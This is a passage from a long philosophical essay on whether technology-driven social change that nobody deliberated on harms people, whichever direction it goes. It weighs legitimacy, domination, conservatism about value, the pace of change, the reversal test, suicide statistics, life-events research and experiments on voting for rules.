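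Technology resembles law more closely in its effects than in its authorship. Legislators tell people what to do and threaten them with penalties, whereas nobody ordered the commuters to stay at home when their train stopped running. Some philosophers think that lawmakers owe people a special justification because they claim a right to be obeyed. If so, a technology that only changes how easy or expensive things are doesn't need one. Others think lawmakers owe it because people can't escape the law. On that view, whether a technology needs the same justification depends on how hard it is to avoid, which varies a good deal. Someone can easily do without a smartwatch, but a lone commuter can't run a railway. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* describes how a powerful AI system might push a population out of one stable pattern of behaviour into a worse one that is hard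 or impossible to leave. A move into a better pattern could be just as hard to undo.

Some technologies also change the conditions under which people would debate them. Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) criticise philosophers who read Winner's essay on artefacts in isolation for concentrating on single devices and their immediate effects, and neglecting how technologies help make politics possible. They connect this role with Hannah Arendt's view that the things people make lie between them and allow them to meet as a public. When a society drifts into a new way of communicating, it changes how its members would discuss that change, whereas a parliament that passes a bad tax can still meet the following week and repeal it.

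Habermas had made a related complaint in *Technical Progress and the Social Life-World*, an essay in a collection he published in 1968. The life-world consists of the shared and mostly unspoken understandings that people rely on in everyday life. Habermas argued that the direction of technical progress still depended largely on interests that nobody had examined in public, so new technical powers intruded on people's ways of living before anyone was ready for them. He wanted a political discussion, with real influence, to connect what a society can do with what its members want once they have thought about it. He didn't think more technology could solve the problem.

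That complaint applies whether or not the new powers do good. But Habermas asked for an ongoing practice of public discussion, and a society could have one without debating every device.

In *Risk Society*, published in German in 1986, the German sociologist Ulrich Beck used the word "subpolitics" for activity that officially counts as business or science but changes society as much as politics does. He argued that laboratories and company boards set off larger changes than the taxes parliaments debate, and with less authority. Medicine was his extreme case, because doctors are already performing a procedure such as in vitro fertilisation by the time legislators consider it, and the public can only discuss what has happened. Beck thought faith in progress took the place of earlier debate, since it let people agree in advance to consequences that nobody had yet named.

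*Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology* (Cooper, 2023) makes this kind of argument about large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT, its developers had settled various questions of value, for instance by filtering what it would write. Users could then approve or disapprove of individual answers and suggest better ones, but they could not use the product to discuss with one another what it should write or where people should use it. ChatGPT also affected people who did not necessarily use it, such as teachers whose pupils did. Cooper concludes that one group of developers cannot give such a system democratic legitimacy by choosing its values for everyone.

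### Power without a ruler

OpenAI's developers at least made choices that somebody could ask them to justify. Only power over people can be legitimate or illegitimate, so if nobody had power over the drifting town, the question of legitimacy doesn't apply to it, just as it doesn't apply to a hard winter.

One reply is that the council had power all along. It could have subsidised the railway, taxed the equipment or called a vote, and the courts would have enforced every sale. Letting people buy what they like is a policy too, and the people who could change it owe residents a reason for keeping it. This seems right, but if residents elected the council freely and could have pressed it to act, its decision to leave the equipment alone is as legitimate as its other decisions, and so is the drift that followed. The reply supports the critic more strongly if the council never decided anything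 because its members shared the belief Winner attacks, that technologies are neutral tools and so raise no political question.

The critic can make a better argument from the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit's account of freedom, in which good results do not excuse domination. According to Pettit, one person dominates another if he can interfere in her choices as he pleases without having to answer to her. The usual example is a slave whose kindly master never interferes and may even improve her life. She is still not free, because he could interfere whenever he liked. A government avoids dominating its citizens only if they share control over what it does. If drift were a form of domination, it would be objectionable whether life got better or worse.

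Pettit's dominator has to be an agent, though, meaning a person or a group organised well enough to act as one. A company owner who can have a feed's algorithm altered fits this description, and X's users are subject to that power whether or not the feed is changing their opinions. The neighbours who bought video equipment do not fit it. The first commuter to leave the train cost each of the others only pennies, too little to pose much of a threat, and the households could not decide anything as a group because they had never organised to do so.

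Some writers have extended the idea of domination to structures such as markets and customs. But a kindly master is objectionable because he could choose to turn cruel, and markets don't make choices. They can ruin people without warning, but so can the weather, and nobody thinks the weather makes us slaves. Perhaps markets differ from the weather because people could bring them under joint control if they tried. In that case, the complaint is that people have no part in running something they could run, which is a different complaint from having a master.

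Patchen Markell, an American political theorist, makes that complaint in *The Insufficiency of Non-Domination* (2008). He thinks Pettit's ideal covers only one of two ways in which people can lose political agency. Domination concerns who controls what happens, while involvement concerns how far people take part in it. For example, a village that has always mended its own roads might start paying a contractor whom it can dismiss at any time. The contractor doesn't dominate the villagers, but they no longer do anything about the roads themselves. Markell calls this kind of loss usurpation, though he thinks it can happen without anyone intending to usurp.

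This describes drift much better than domination does, and it seems to apply whether or not the roads improve. But before the equipment came, the commuters had no say in the railway timetable, and their way of life was no more a joint project than the lunches are now. They missed a chance to become involved, rather than losing involvement they already had. Fifteen years later the council has more candidates than seats, so over the whole period this drift increased people's involvement in common affairs, whereas the drift that left council seats unfilled reduced it. Measured that way, whether there is a loss depends on the direction of the change. The Indian villages that got cable television are similar, because the women whose autonomy improved presumably took a larger part in decisions afterwards.

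A defender could say that sitting on the council for ten years doesn't make up for missing the one decision that reshaped the town. That may be true of some decisions, but it seems unconvincing in the case of a woman in one of those villages, who had no voice in the old arrangements and has some in the new ones.

### Consent at the till and consent afterwards

The residents may have consented through their purchases, but this argument works only when a product's effects stay with the buyer. People express preferences by buying things more often than governments consult them, and their purchases reflect how much they want something as well as whether they want it. That is enough when only the buyer is affected, and no public inquiry is needed. When the effects spread, a purchase doesn't show what the buyer thinks of them, since a household can buy video equipment without wanting a town without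 trains.

Shoppers in the tomato case had even less information. The saving of five to seven dollars a ton was less than a cent a kilo, so even if the growers had passed all of it on, hardly any shoppers could have noticed it, let alone treated their purchase as a vote on who should farm in California. The farm workers had far more at stake, but in the market they could only offer labour that growers no longer wanted. People also bring very different amounts of money to a market, whereas Manin and Cohen want them to reason together as equals. And consent means most when refusing is easy, but diners who would never have worn Google Glass still had to eat in front of people who did.

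Legislation after the fact is a better substitute. Winner describes how American buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through long neglect rather than intent. In the 1970s disabled people organised and pointed this out, and many of these things were then redesigned. Hardly anyone had deliberated about the height of kerbs beforehand, but people could still deliberate about it later and lower them.

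Abiri wants to build this kind of second look into the law on AI. People should be able to challenge a system's decisions about them, have someone impartial review those decisions, and get mistakes corrected. Abiri also wants bodies that the public already recognises to set the most important rules and explain them in ways that make sense locally. A company's own appeals process doesn't go far enough. Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what people may post, can make those decisions less arbitrary, but it can't justify Meta having so much power over public speech.

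Later lawmaking can stand in for earlier consent only if the lawmakers can say no. Winner has doubts about whether they can. He argues that whether a society uses a technology at all usually matters far more than how it uses it, and he suspects that regulators often just administer settled practices more neatly. The people consulted will also have changed. If the drifting town votes in its fifteenth year, the voters will be home workers, some of whom barely remember the train.

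If the residents do have a real choice, however, any harm lasts only until they vote to keep the new arrangements, and the council could hold that vote immediately.

### Organised interests

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han think it is a mistake to treat deliberation as the model of democracy. They criticize a group of proposals for improving democracy with AI, many of which rely on small, randomly chosen assemblies that deliberate and then disband. They object that these proposals leave out power. In their view, citizens usually form opinions within families and other groups rather than alone, and they go into politics to advance a cause they have joined, not to set their interests aside for the sake of discussion. Democracy lasts because people who lose this time think they might win next time, which gives them a reason to keep bargaining that a brief assembly of strangers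 does not provide.

Cohen has conceded part of this. *Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (2009), a discussion on the blog Crooked Timber, quotes a later essay in which he says that his ideal procedure, like Habermas's, assumes away inequalities of power. Farrell and Han say that they exaggerate the contrast for clarity, and they accept that occasional deliberation can be a useful supplement.

One of their examples is the algorithm that decides which American patients receive donated kidneys. Doctors and scientists dominated the argument at first, but they had to include patients and donors' families, who had their own ideas of what was fair. Reaching a compromise took a decade. Not everyone was happy with it, but most of those involved could accept it. These people had a strong personal stake in the result, and some of their lives depended on it.

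Farrell and Han take their idea of a public from Dewey. People affected by what others do become a public when they notice the effects and act together to control them. On this account, the critic of the drifting town puts too much weight on whether the whole town debated the equipment. It matters more whether the people with something to lose could organise and make others bargain with them. If the café owners by the station could have organised but didn't, or organised and lost, it is hard to see a democratic failure. If the town gave them no way to press their case, that was a democratic failure regardless of what happened to the trains.

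People can't organise against effects they haven't noticed, which is a serious problem when the effects are bad. But if a change is wholly welcome, there may be no problem for a public to form around. The critic can still say that bargaining is a collective process too, and that no one in the drifting town bargained over the trains or deliberated about them. So Farrell and Han show that a missing debate is only weak evidence that drift is illegitimate, but they don't show that drift is legitimate.

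### Dignity when the decision is right

Suppose the drift did lack legitimacy. That might wrong the residents without harming them, as the napping trespasser wronged the owner of the house.

Illegitimate power often harms people through its consequences. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* points out that people resist or abandon arrangements they regard as illegitimate, so coordination breaks down. But residents who welcome the change don't want to resist it. Exclusion can also harm people by marking them as inferior, as it did when men could vote and women couldn't. Nobody in the drifting town had a vote on the trains, so the lack of one didn't mark any resident as inferior to the others.

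Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, gives a more direct reason to think people lose something even when the outcome is right. She argues that handing high-stakes decisions to AI threatens human dignity even if the AI always reaches the conclusion human experts would have reached. Her argument, like the comparison between the towns, holds the result fixed to isolate what else might matter.

Susienka's main cases involve people who already have duties to one another, such as a judge and a defendant or a doctor and a patient. She thinks someone sentenced to life in prison is entitled to have that judgement made by a person who understands what it will mean for his life. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight. Someone who merely reports a system's output doesn't bear it, and so denies the defendant what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, the respect due to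 anyone as a person. Having a human check the output may not help much, because a supervisor under pressure to agree with the machine will rarely overrule it and may be there mainly to take the blame.

Susienka overstates her objection that AI judges people by statistics, which she says reveal nothing about any individual case. A doctor who picks a treatment because it worked in a large trial also relies on statistics, and patients are usually glad of it. But the point about responsibility doesn't depend on that objection, because a doctor can use the trial and still be the one who decides.

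Drift differs from a court case because nobody, human or machine, makes a decision about anyone. But Susienka says that fellow citizens have duties to one another, and that recognition also fails when responsibility is spread so thinly through a community that no one feels it. That fairly describes what happened to the café owner by the station. Her trade disappeared without anyone considering what the change would do to her and concluding that it was worth it.

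In the debating town, people did consider it, and they listened to the café owner for two winters before voting to go ahead. She may prefer that, since her neighbours at least took her seriously, or she may find it worse to have been ruined on purpose. If she does prefer it, then the café owner in the drifting town has lost the recognition Susienka identifies as well as her income. Her customers, who now eat lunch with their friends, made no sacrifice that anyone needed to explain to them. The loss of recognition seems to fall on the people for whom the change was bad, so the direction of the change matters even here, at least for each person taken separately.

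Susienka also thinks that people who hand over decisions stop practising moral judgement and lose what Dewey called effective responsibility, the sense that they have a real part in shaping their society. This looks like a harm in the ordinary sense, because it leaves people less capable than they were. Susienka follows Martha Nussbaum in thinking that a life worthy of human dignity lets a person develop central human abilities. Someone might not notice or mind this loss. She thinks the damage is present in a single case but becomes serious as the habit spreads. One welcome drift in a town with an active council probably does very little damage. A society that has drifted through every large change for a century may be seriously harmed, but the harm would then come from the habit, and it would be hard to assign a share of it to any one device.

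Susienka doesn't claim that these losses outweigh everything else. AI may sometimes be the best option available, and someone who has suffered under prejudiced judges may reasonably prefer a machine. So her argument shows, at most, that the change is harmful in one respect. She mentions a 2021 poll in which more than half of Europeans said they would support replacing some of their legislators with AI. If legitimacy were simply acceptance, this support would count in favour of replacing them. She takes it instead as a reason to ask how people came to trust one another so little.

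*Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy* (Lazar and Manuali, 2024) reviews projects that use language models in collective decisions. In one, researchers used survey data from Brazil's 2022 election to train models to predict individuals' political preferences, so that the models might eventually stand in for them. A good enough model could predict how the drifting town would have voted. Lazar and Manuali oppose automating the parts of democracy that are valuable for their own sake, though they think language models could help people find information and form publics. If they are right, a reliable prediction that the residents would have said yes is no replacement for asking them. It doesn't follow that every resident is worse off for not having been asked, since some would have skipped all the meetings and it is hard to say what they lost.

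## Whether change is a loss in either direction

There is probably a resident of the drifting town who likes her new life and would have skipped every meeting about the change, but still misses the 7.40 train, where she talked to the same four people for eleven years. Losing the train bothers her even though she doesn't mind having had no say.

Her case suggests another reason unchosen change can seem harmful even when it turns out well. Perhaps the change itself does the harm, because people lose things they had and must adjust to new ones, and it would have done the same harm if the town had debated it for years. People would then lose something whichever way the change went, as the direction-neutral claim holds, but the lack of deliberation would not be the cause.

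### Existing things and better replacements

G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when something of greater value could replace it. Suppose a museum can melt down a fine statue and make a slightly better one from the metal. Someone who cares only about the amount of beauty would do it. Cohen thinks that anyone who did this happily would mistreat the old statue by treating it as a mere container for beauty. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, explains this as the difference between caring about a thing's value and caring about the thing itself. For example, someone who would end a good friendship to make room for a slightly better one doesn't seem to care much about the friend.

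Cohen also gives a more personal reason for keeping things. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) gives the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress because it is the one she wore, although she could buy a finer one. Cohen's remaining idea is that people should accept some things as given and not try to shape everything. That idea seems to favour drift, since a town that votes on its way of life is trying to shape it.

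Other considerations can outweigh the bias. In another example from Pugh and colleagues, a family has an old, arthritic dog called Jessie, and a friend offers them a livelier puppy. They should keep Jessie even if the puppy would make a better pet. If Jessie were blind, deaf and in pain, it might be right to put her down, but they should still be sorry to lose her. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Finding Oneself in the Other* also describes Cohen's bias as not absolute. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, Harry (2007) quotes Cohen telling his readers not to expect an answer about how much weight the bias should carry, and partly disagrees with him about that.

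On this view, the drifting town lost something even though everyone's well-being rose from 60 to 75. The companionship on the 7.40 train was good and no longer exists. Lunch with the neighbours is also good, but it doesn't bring that companionship back. The town where life got worse lost the same companionship, so Cohen does identify a loss that occurs whichever way the change goes.

Such a loss may not harm anyone, though. If a curator melts down a statue that had stood forgotten in a storeroom, there is something to regret, but nobody's life is worse. Personal value better supports the direction-neutral claim, because when someone loses a thing that mattered to her, she is the one who suffers.

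The view also covers only things that were worth keeping. In the Indian villages that got cable television, the belief that a husband may beat his wife faded, and nobody need regret that. Cohen might not have been satisfied with this reply. Pugh and colleagues quote his discussion of a genetic treatment that would eliminate envy. He would not want to remove all of humanity's bad features, partly because they belong to the package that makes people the particular creatures we cherish. One could say the same of a village's way of life, but it is much harder to cherish the whole package when other people are beaten as part of it.

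Nebel raises a problem that is especially awkward for anyone who uses Cohen's principle to argue against drift. Suppose All Souls College in Oxford, one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth keeping, starts hosting kindergarten birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely want to reverse the changes. But the new college exists and may have some value, so his principle gives a reason to keep it and no reason to restore the old one. In the fifteenth year of the drifting town, the lunches are the existing valuable thing, so a consistent follower of Cohen who had opposed the change while it was happening would now oppose undoing it.

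Nebel also doubts that everything valuable calls for preservation. Nobody has a reason to keep a sandcastle standing for ever, and a person enjoying a pleasant sensation would happily swap it for a better one. Some of what a society loses is probably also valuable without calling for preservation.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler avoids some of these problems by basing the reason to conserve on people's attachments. As Nebel reports his view, we have reason to preserve the valuable things that we ourselves value, and we can become attached only to things we are acquainted with. Before the change, the commuters could therefore be attached to the 7.40 train but not to lunches that had never happened. This explains why the prospect of a good replacement doesn't console people. It also means that a resident who still misses the train can have reason to want it back.

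Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, gives a simpler account, in which people become attached to the things that make up their lives, including things of fairly neutral value, and breaking an attachment is painful. This pain is a harm on almost any theory of well-being, and even a change for the better can cause it. But the size of the harm depends on who was attached to what. A resident who always hated the train is not harmed in this way when it stops running, and neither is a child born afterwards.

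Whether a change is a loss also depends on how long people have lived with what it replaces. Pugh and colleagues imagine that Michelangelo could destroy his statue of David and use the rare material for a better statue of Eve. Most people would object. They would object much less if he had finished Eve that morning and wanted to replace the statue with something better still, because nobody has lived with it yet. By the same reasoning, a two-year-old custom has a weaker claim to protection than one that has lasted two centuries.

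### How fast a change goes

Attachments take time to form and to loosen, so it should matter how quickly people have to give them up. Karl Polanyi (1944), in *The Great Transformation*, a history of the market economy, argues that speed matters for practical reasons too. His example is enclosure in Tudor England, where landlords fenced open fields and common land and often turned ploughland into sheep pasture. Enclosed land was worth two or three times as much as unenclosed land, and the wool supplied an industry that later gave many people work. But in the meantime, landlords tore down houses and villages emptied.

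The Crown resisted enclosure from the 1490s or earlier until the 1640s. Nineteenth-century historians dismissed its laws as futile because enclosure went ahead anyway. Polanyi replies that a law can slow a trend without stopping it, and that slowing enclosure may have been worthwhile: "The rate of change is often of no less importance than the direction". He adds that people may well be able to control the pace of a change, though they often can't choose its direction.

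The rate of change matters because people need time to adjust. Suppose enclosure will eventually remove 1,000 farm jobs from a county, and the wool trade can take on 100 extra people a year.

| Landlords remove the jobs over | Most people out of work at the end of any year | Total years of unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900 | 4,500 |
| 5 years | 500 | 2,500 |
| 10 years | 0 | 0 |

In every row the county ends with the same fields and the same jobs. The unemployment comes entirely from removing jobs faster than the wool trade can replace them. But going slowly delays the gains from enclosure, and a county that took a century over it would give up a lot of wool without reducing unemployment any further.

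It is less certain that the Crown slowed enclosure enough to matter. Polanyi says that England escaped grave damage only because of the Crown, but also that the laws never seem to have obstructed the movement seriously. Landlords packed juries with their own servants, and some escaped a penalty by ploughing a single furrow across a field. He cites Spain as a warning, because overgrazing by sheep ruined its soil in the seventeenth century, but Spain differed from England in many other ways. The general point about adjustment is more convincing than the history. The economist Joseph Stiglitz applies it to Russia in his foreword to the 2001 edition of Polanyi's book. He writes that the speed and manner of the reforms after communism damaged people's ties with one another, while the economy shrank by almost half and poverty rose from 2 per cent of the population to nearly 50.

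On the rival explanation, the harm comes from speed, and it can accompany changes for better or worse. Some proposals to slow AI development rest on similar reasoning. But gradual change would do very little of this harm. If the households bought their video equipment over ten years, and the café owners by the station had time to retrain or retire, they would have no complaint under Polanyi's argument.

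Debate is also not the only way to slow a change. Polanyi says that a community should slow an "undirected" change when it thinks the pace is too fast, but in his account of enclosure, kings, bishops and royal courts did the slowing, and he describes their rule as paternalistic. Parliament debated enclosure and sided with the enclosers. It represented landowners much better than it represented evicted villagers, so its record isn't a fair test of public deliberation, but it does show that a body can debate a change and then speed it up.

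### The reversal test

People who think that change is a loss in either direction may simply prefer what they are used to. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, propose a way to check for this. They define status quo bias as an irrational preference for an option because it preserves the existing state of affairs, and they cite evidence that it is common. In one study, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those who already had a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that a second group had. Of that second group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one. The groups might have had different needs, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if so many people in both already had the service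 that suited them best.

The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a certain parameter would have bad consequences overall. If she thinks that changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad overall, she has to explain why "our position cannot be improved through changes to this parameter". If she can't, there is reason to suspect her of status quo bias.

The test relies on a curve that plots how good life is against the value of some parameter. Most points on the curve are on a slope, where a small change in one direction makes life better. Only a few are at a peak, where a small change in either direction makes life worse, so it would be surprising if a society happened to be at one.

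The commuters spend ten hours a week on the train. A resident who thinks it would be bad to cut this to five hours presumably doesn't want it raised to fifteen either. She then has to explain why ten is the best number, even though it depends only on the distance to the city and the speed of the trains. She might say that an hour each way is just long enough for a proper conversation. If she has no such answer, she probably prefers ten hours because that is her current commute.

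The test has limits that matter for society-wide changes. It applies only where there is a parameter that can go up or down, and a custom such as greeting strangers in church doesn't obviously have one. Bostrom and Ord also accept that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, because a long stretch of the curve is more likely to contain a peak than a short one. Finally, the test concerns only what is bad overall. A person can accept that five hours would be better than ten and still think she would lose something in getting there, so the test doesn't address the more modest claim that unchosen change is a harm in one respect.

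Someone who dislikes change in either direction can also try to answer the test. One answer is that making the change would be expensive, which Bostrom and Ord accept in some cases. They think that the metric system is better than American units but that the United States might still be right not to switch. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit, and people would have to replace their clothes and alter their buildings. A person can object on these grounds without believing that the present average height is ideal.

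The trouble with this answer is that the harm of adjusting happens once, while a benefit can last indefinitely. Suppose adjusting to home working takes 30 point-years of well-being from each resident of the drifting town, where a point-year is one point of well-being for one year. If the change then leaves each resident 15 points better off, they make up the loss within two years. Over fifteen years, each gains 225 point-years and loses 30, for a net gain of 195. In the town where the change leaves residents 15 points worse off, each loses 225 point-years over the same period, plus the 30 from adjusting. Adjusting is a harm in both towns, but over fifteen years it makes a change for the better bad overall only if the improvement is less than 2 points.

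Bostrom and Ord designed a further version, the double reversal test, partly to deal with costs of this kind. In their example, poison in the water is about to damage everyone's brains slightly, and a safe gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Taking the therapy seems right. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and people will become cleverer than they originally were unless somebody intervenes. It would be absurd to poison the water again to prevent this. The higher intelligence must therefore be worth the costs of getting used to it, so there is a strong case for the therapy even without the poison.

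In the railway version, a landslide doubles the journey time, which would raise commuting from ten hours a week to twenty. Residents buy video equipment and travel half as often, keeping the total at ten. When the railway later clears the line, travelling half as often takes only five hours. Hardly anyone would propose slowing the trains to get back to ten, so five hours was probably better than ten all along.

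This version also counts against the strongest form of the direction-neutral claim, because nobody planned the improvement at the end. People judge that it would be silly to undo it, which suggests they don't think unplanned improvements are bad overall. A defender can fairly answer that leaving a change alone is itself a decision, at least if someone really considers the alternative.

Attachment to particular things is a better answer to the test. Bostrom and Ord describe an experiment in which students received a mug or a bar of chocolate at random and could then swap. About 90 per cent kept what they had, though by chance roughly half should have received the gift they liked less. Bostrom and Ord allow that the students may have become fond of their mugs, which wouldn't be irrational. In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, Nebel goes further and argues that a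 bias towards the status quo is sometimes fully rational, because it can be rational to favour existing things of value.

This answer passes the test because it doesn't require the present to be optimal. The woman who misses the 7.40 can agree that many other arrangements would be at least as good and still not want to lose this one. But the answer applies only to things people are attached to, and a large enough benefit can outweigh the reason it gives them for reluctance. Bostrom and Ord would add that people may misjudge how strongly they will feel about a change, and they cite evidence that people overestimate how long such feelings last.

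The remaining answer is to object to how a change comes about. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that they mainly set aside the possibility that a state of affairs is worth less because of the way it arose, so this objection survives too, though only because they didn't test it. Someone who complains about drift may also pass a reversal test on a different parameter, the amount of control people have over social change. Bostrom and Ord think the philosopher Michael Sandel passes in this way when he objects to parents choosing their children's genes, because he seems to think parents already control too much. A critic of drift thinks citizens control too little, so neither is defending the present amount. But the critic is then making an argument about autonomy or legitimacy, and the idea that change is a loss in itself adds no support to it.

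### Suicide in booms and slumps

If change itself harms people, the harm should be visible after welcome changes as well as unwelcome ones. In *Suicide* (1897), the French sociologist Émile Durkheim compared official suicide counts with economic events and argued that the counts rose after sudden prosperity as they did after a crash.

Durkheim's example of a crash was Vienna, where a financial crisis began in 1873. The city had 141 suicides in 1872 and 216 in 1874, an increase of 53 per cent. His example of prosperity was Italy after unification, where suicides hardly changed in the late 1860s and then rose by about a third between 1871 and 1877, while trade and industry expanded. He also noted that poor regions such as Calabria had very few suicides, so poverty could not be the cause.

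Durkheim explained this with a theory of wants. He thought that human wants have no natural limit, and that people are content only because their society teaches them what someone in their position can reasonably expect. A sudden change of fortune, up or down, leaves them without these social rules, a condition he called anomie. The newly rich, for example, are never satisfied because they keep wanting more.

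Durkheim's evidence that suicide rises in booms is weak. Suicide rates were rising across much of Europe during the nineteenth century, so almost any boom would have coincided with an increase. Italy was a new state, and part of its increase may have come from better record-keeping. Durkheim also chose the episodes himself and had no similar country without a boom for comparison.

Later researchers have had far more data, and most of it contradicts him about booms. *Impact of Business Cycles on US Suicide Rates, 1928–2007* (Luo et al., 2011) found that the American suicide rate generally rose in recessions and fell in expansions. It went from 18.0 per 100,000 people in 1928 to a record 22.1 in 1932, during the Great Depression. Christopher Ruhm's *Are Recessions Good for Your Health?* (2000) compared American states with their own past between 1972 and 1991, to remove the effects of nationwide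 trends and lasting differences between states. It found that suicides rose by about 1.3 per cent for each extra percentage point of unemployment. David Stuckler and colleagues (2009) found a corresponding rise of about 0.8 per cent among people under 65 in 26 European countries between 1970 and 2007.

These figures support Durkheim's claim about crashes but count against his claim about prosperity, since suicides tend to fall when unemployment falls. He could reply that an ordinary economic upturn isn't an upheaval, because people have seen good years before and know what to expect.

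China since the 1990s is a better test, because few populations have become richer so quickly or changed their way of life so much, and very few of its people had voted for the change. In the late 1990s its suicide rate was about 23 per 100,000 people a year, among the higher rates in the world. By 2009 to 2011 it was below 10. Prosperity may be only one of several causes. Many young women also left villages where they had lived under the authority of their husbands' families and where poisonous pesticides were always within reach. Still, it is hard to find any sign that the speed of the change drove people to suicide.

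More people die when the economy is doing well, although Durkheim's theory doesn't explain why. Ruhm found that when unemployment rose by a percentage point, total deaths fell by about 0.5 per cent, with fewer deaths from heart disease and road accidents. People seem to drive more and look after themselves less when there is plenty of work. The extra deaths are a harm that comes with a welcome change. But if change were harmful in both directions, deaths would also rise in a slump, and they fall instead.

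### Weddings, promotions and dismissals

Psychologists have looked for the same effect in individual lives. Thomas Holmes and Richard Rahe published the *Social Readjustment Rating Scale* in 1967, assuming that having to adjust makes people ill whether or not they like the change. They gave 394 people a list of 43 events, set the score for marriage, and asked them to rate how much readjustment each other event would take compared with marriage, regardless of whether it was desirable.

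On the resulting scale, the death of a spouse scores 100, divorce 73, marriage 50, losing one's job 47, pregnancy 40, an outstanding personal achievement 28 and Christmas 12. Marriage, pregnancy, an outstanding achievement and Christmas in the same year add up to 130, nearly three times the score for losing one's job.

This comes very close to a direction-neutral measure of harm. A resident of either drifting town could score 25 points for a change in living conditions, 24 for revising her personal habits, 20 for a change in working hours or conditions and 18 for a change in social activities. Her total would be 87 whether her social life had improved or worsened, and it would be the same in the debating towns.

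The scale does predict illness, but only weakly. In a study of about 2,700 American sailors, Rahe and colleagues recorded the changes in the men's lives in the months before a cruise, then counted their illnesses at sea. The correlation was about 0.12, which means the scores account for between 1 and 2 per cent of the variation in illness.

Even that small effect might come entirely from the bad events. In *Desirable Versus Undesirable Life Events* (1975), Amiram Vinokur and Melvin Selzer analyzed the two kinds separately, using questionnaires from about a thousand people. Undesirable events were associated with tension, depression and other signs of distress, but desirable events had little or no association with them. Weddings and promotions also require people to adjust, so if adjustment itself were harmful, they should have been associated with distress too.

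Eugene Paykel and colleagues had found a similar result in 1969 by comparing 185 depressed patients with 185 members of the general public. The researchers asked about the six months before the depression began, or a comparable period for the public. About 45 per cent of the patients and 17 per cent of the public reported an undesirable event. The researchers also counted exits, in which someone leaves a person's life through death, separation or moving away, and entrances, such as a marriage or a birth. A quarter of the patients had experienced an exit, compared with one in twenty of the public, while entrances were about equally common in both groups.

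This fits Quigley's view, that the hurt comes from losing attachments, better than the view that it comes from adjusting. A new baby disrupts a household more than almost anything else, but it doesn't take anybody away. A welcome change can still mean losing people, as when a woman gets a better job in a city where she knows no one. The resident who misses the four people on the 7.40 is in that position, even if she would rate the change as desirable overall.

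Both studies asked people to recall events, and someone who is already miserable may remember more bad ones or judge neutral ones more harshly. That would exaggerate the effect of bad events, but it doesn't explain why good events seem to do so little damage. There is some evidence that good events harm certain people. In *The Cost of Good Fortune* (1989), Jonathon Brown and Kevin McGill found that pleasant events went with more illness among people with low self-esteem, but not among those with higher self-esteem. They suggested that success is unsettling when it conflicts with what someone believes about herself. If so, some residents of a town that changes for the better may suffer for it, but most probably wouldn't, and the effect would depend on their self-esteem rather than on how the change came about.

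### If the town had debated it

These drawbacks are real in some cases, and the debating town would have faced most of them too. In both towns the 7.40 train stops running, and anyone attached to it loses it. Households in both have to learn to work from the spare bedroom, and the café by the station has no customers. A resident who voted for home working can still be surprised that she misses her old companions.

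A debate might have reduced the losses. The residents might have kept one train a week, or helped the café owner move her business to the square. But the objection to drift would then be that it led to a worse result, not that nobody chose it.

A debate might also have slowed the change, which by Polanyi's reasoning could help people adjust. Two winters of meetings would have given the café owner two years' notice. But any other delay of the same length would have helped her as much, whether it came from a shortage of video equipment or from a king who disliked it. Deliberation can also make a change more abrupt. People who drift into a new habit often do so one household at a time, at their own pace. In Sweden, by contrast, parliament voted in 1963 to move traffic from the left side of the road to the right, and the whole country switched on a single night in September 1967.

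So the pain of losing things and the strain of adjusting don't support the claim that a lack of deliberation is itself a harm. Both occur with chosen and unchosen changes alike, apart from differences in pace and result that have other explanations. A defender of the claim could still argue that the same loss hurts less when people have had a say in it. The woman who misses the 7.40 might find its absence easier to bear if she had voted to end it, or she might blame herself every morning. Life-events research on welcome and unwelcome change can't settle which, because it compares different events rather than the same event with and without consultation.

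## Experiments on consultation and deliberation

The woman who misses the discontinued 7.40 train might mind its loss less if she had voted to end it. To test whether having a say makes this difference, researchers have to give people the same result with and without one, which is easier with small sums of money in a laboratory than with train services. Debate might also matter because of the conclusions people reach through it, so other researchers have compared how opinions change after organised discussion with how they change under some other influence.

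### Voting for a fine

Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, tested whether a rule works better when the people under it have voted for it. They divided 276 students at Brown University into anonymous groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every student faced another member of the group, and both chose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperated, each earned 50 points, and if both defected, each earned 40. If only one defected, the defector earned 60 and the cooperator earned 10. Defecting therefore earned a student more points whatever the other did, and by the tenth round only about 7 per cent were cooperating.

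The students then voted on whether to cut the defector's 60 points to 48, in effect a fine for taking advantage of a cooperator. With the fine in place, a student can expect to earn more points by cooperating only if they are about 94 per cent sure that the other student will cooperate too. The fine therefore works only if students expect it to make others cooperate.

In each group, the computer chose at random whether to count the votes. If it did not count them, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. Students found out whether their votes had counted and whether the fine applied, and then played ten more rounds. Some groups therefore played under a fine they had voted for, and others under an identical fine that the computer had picked.

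In the first round after the vote, 72 per cent of students cooperated when their group had voted for a fine, and 50 per cent did when the computer had imposed one. Part of this gap would have appeared even if voting itself had no effect, because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who want one, and those people are more cooperative. Dal Bó and colleagues controlled for this by comparing students who had cast the same vote.

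| The student's own vote | Cooperation when the group voted in the fine | Cooperation when the computer imposed it |
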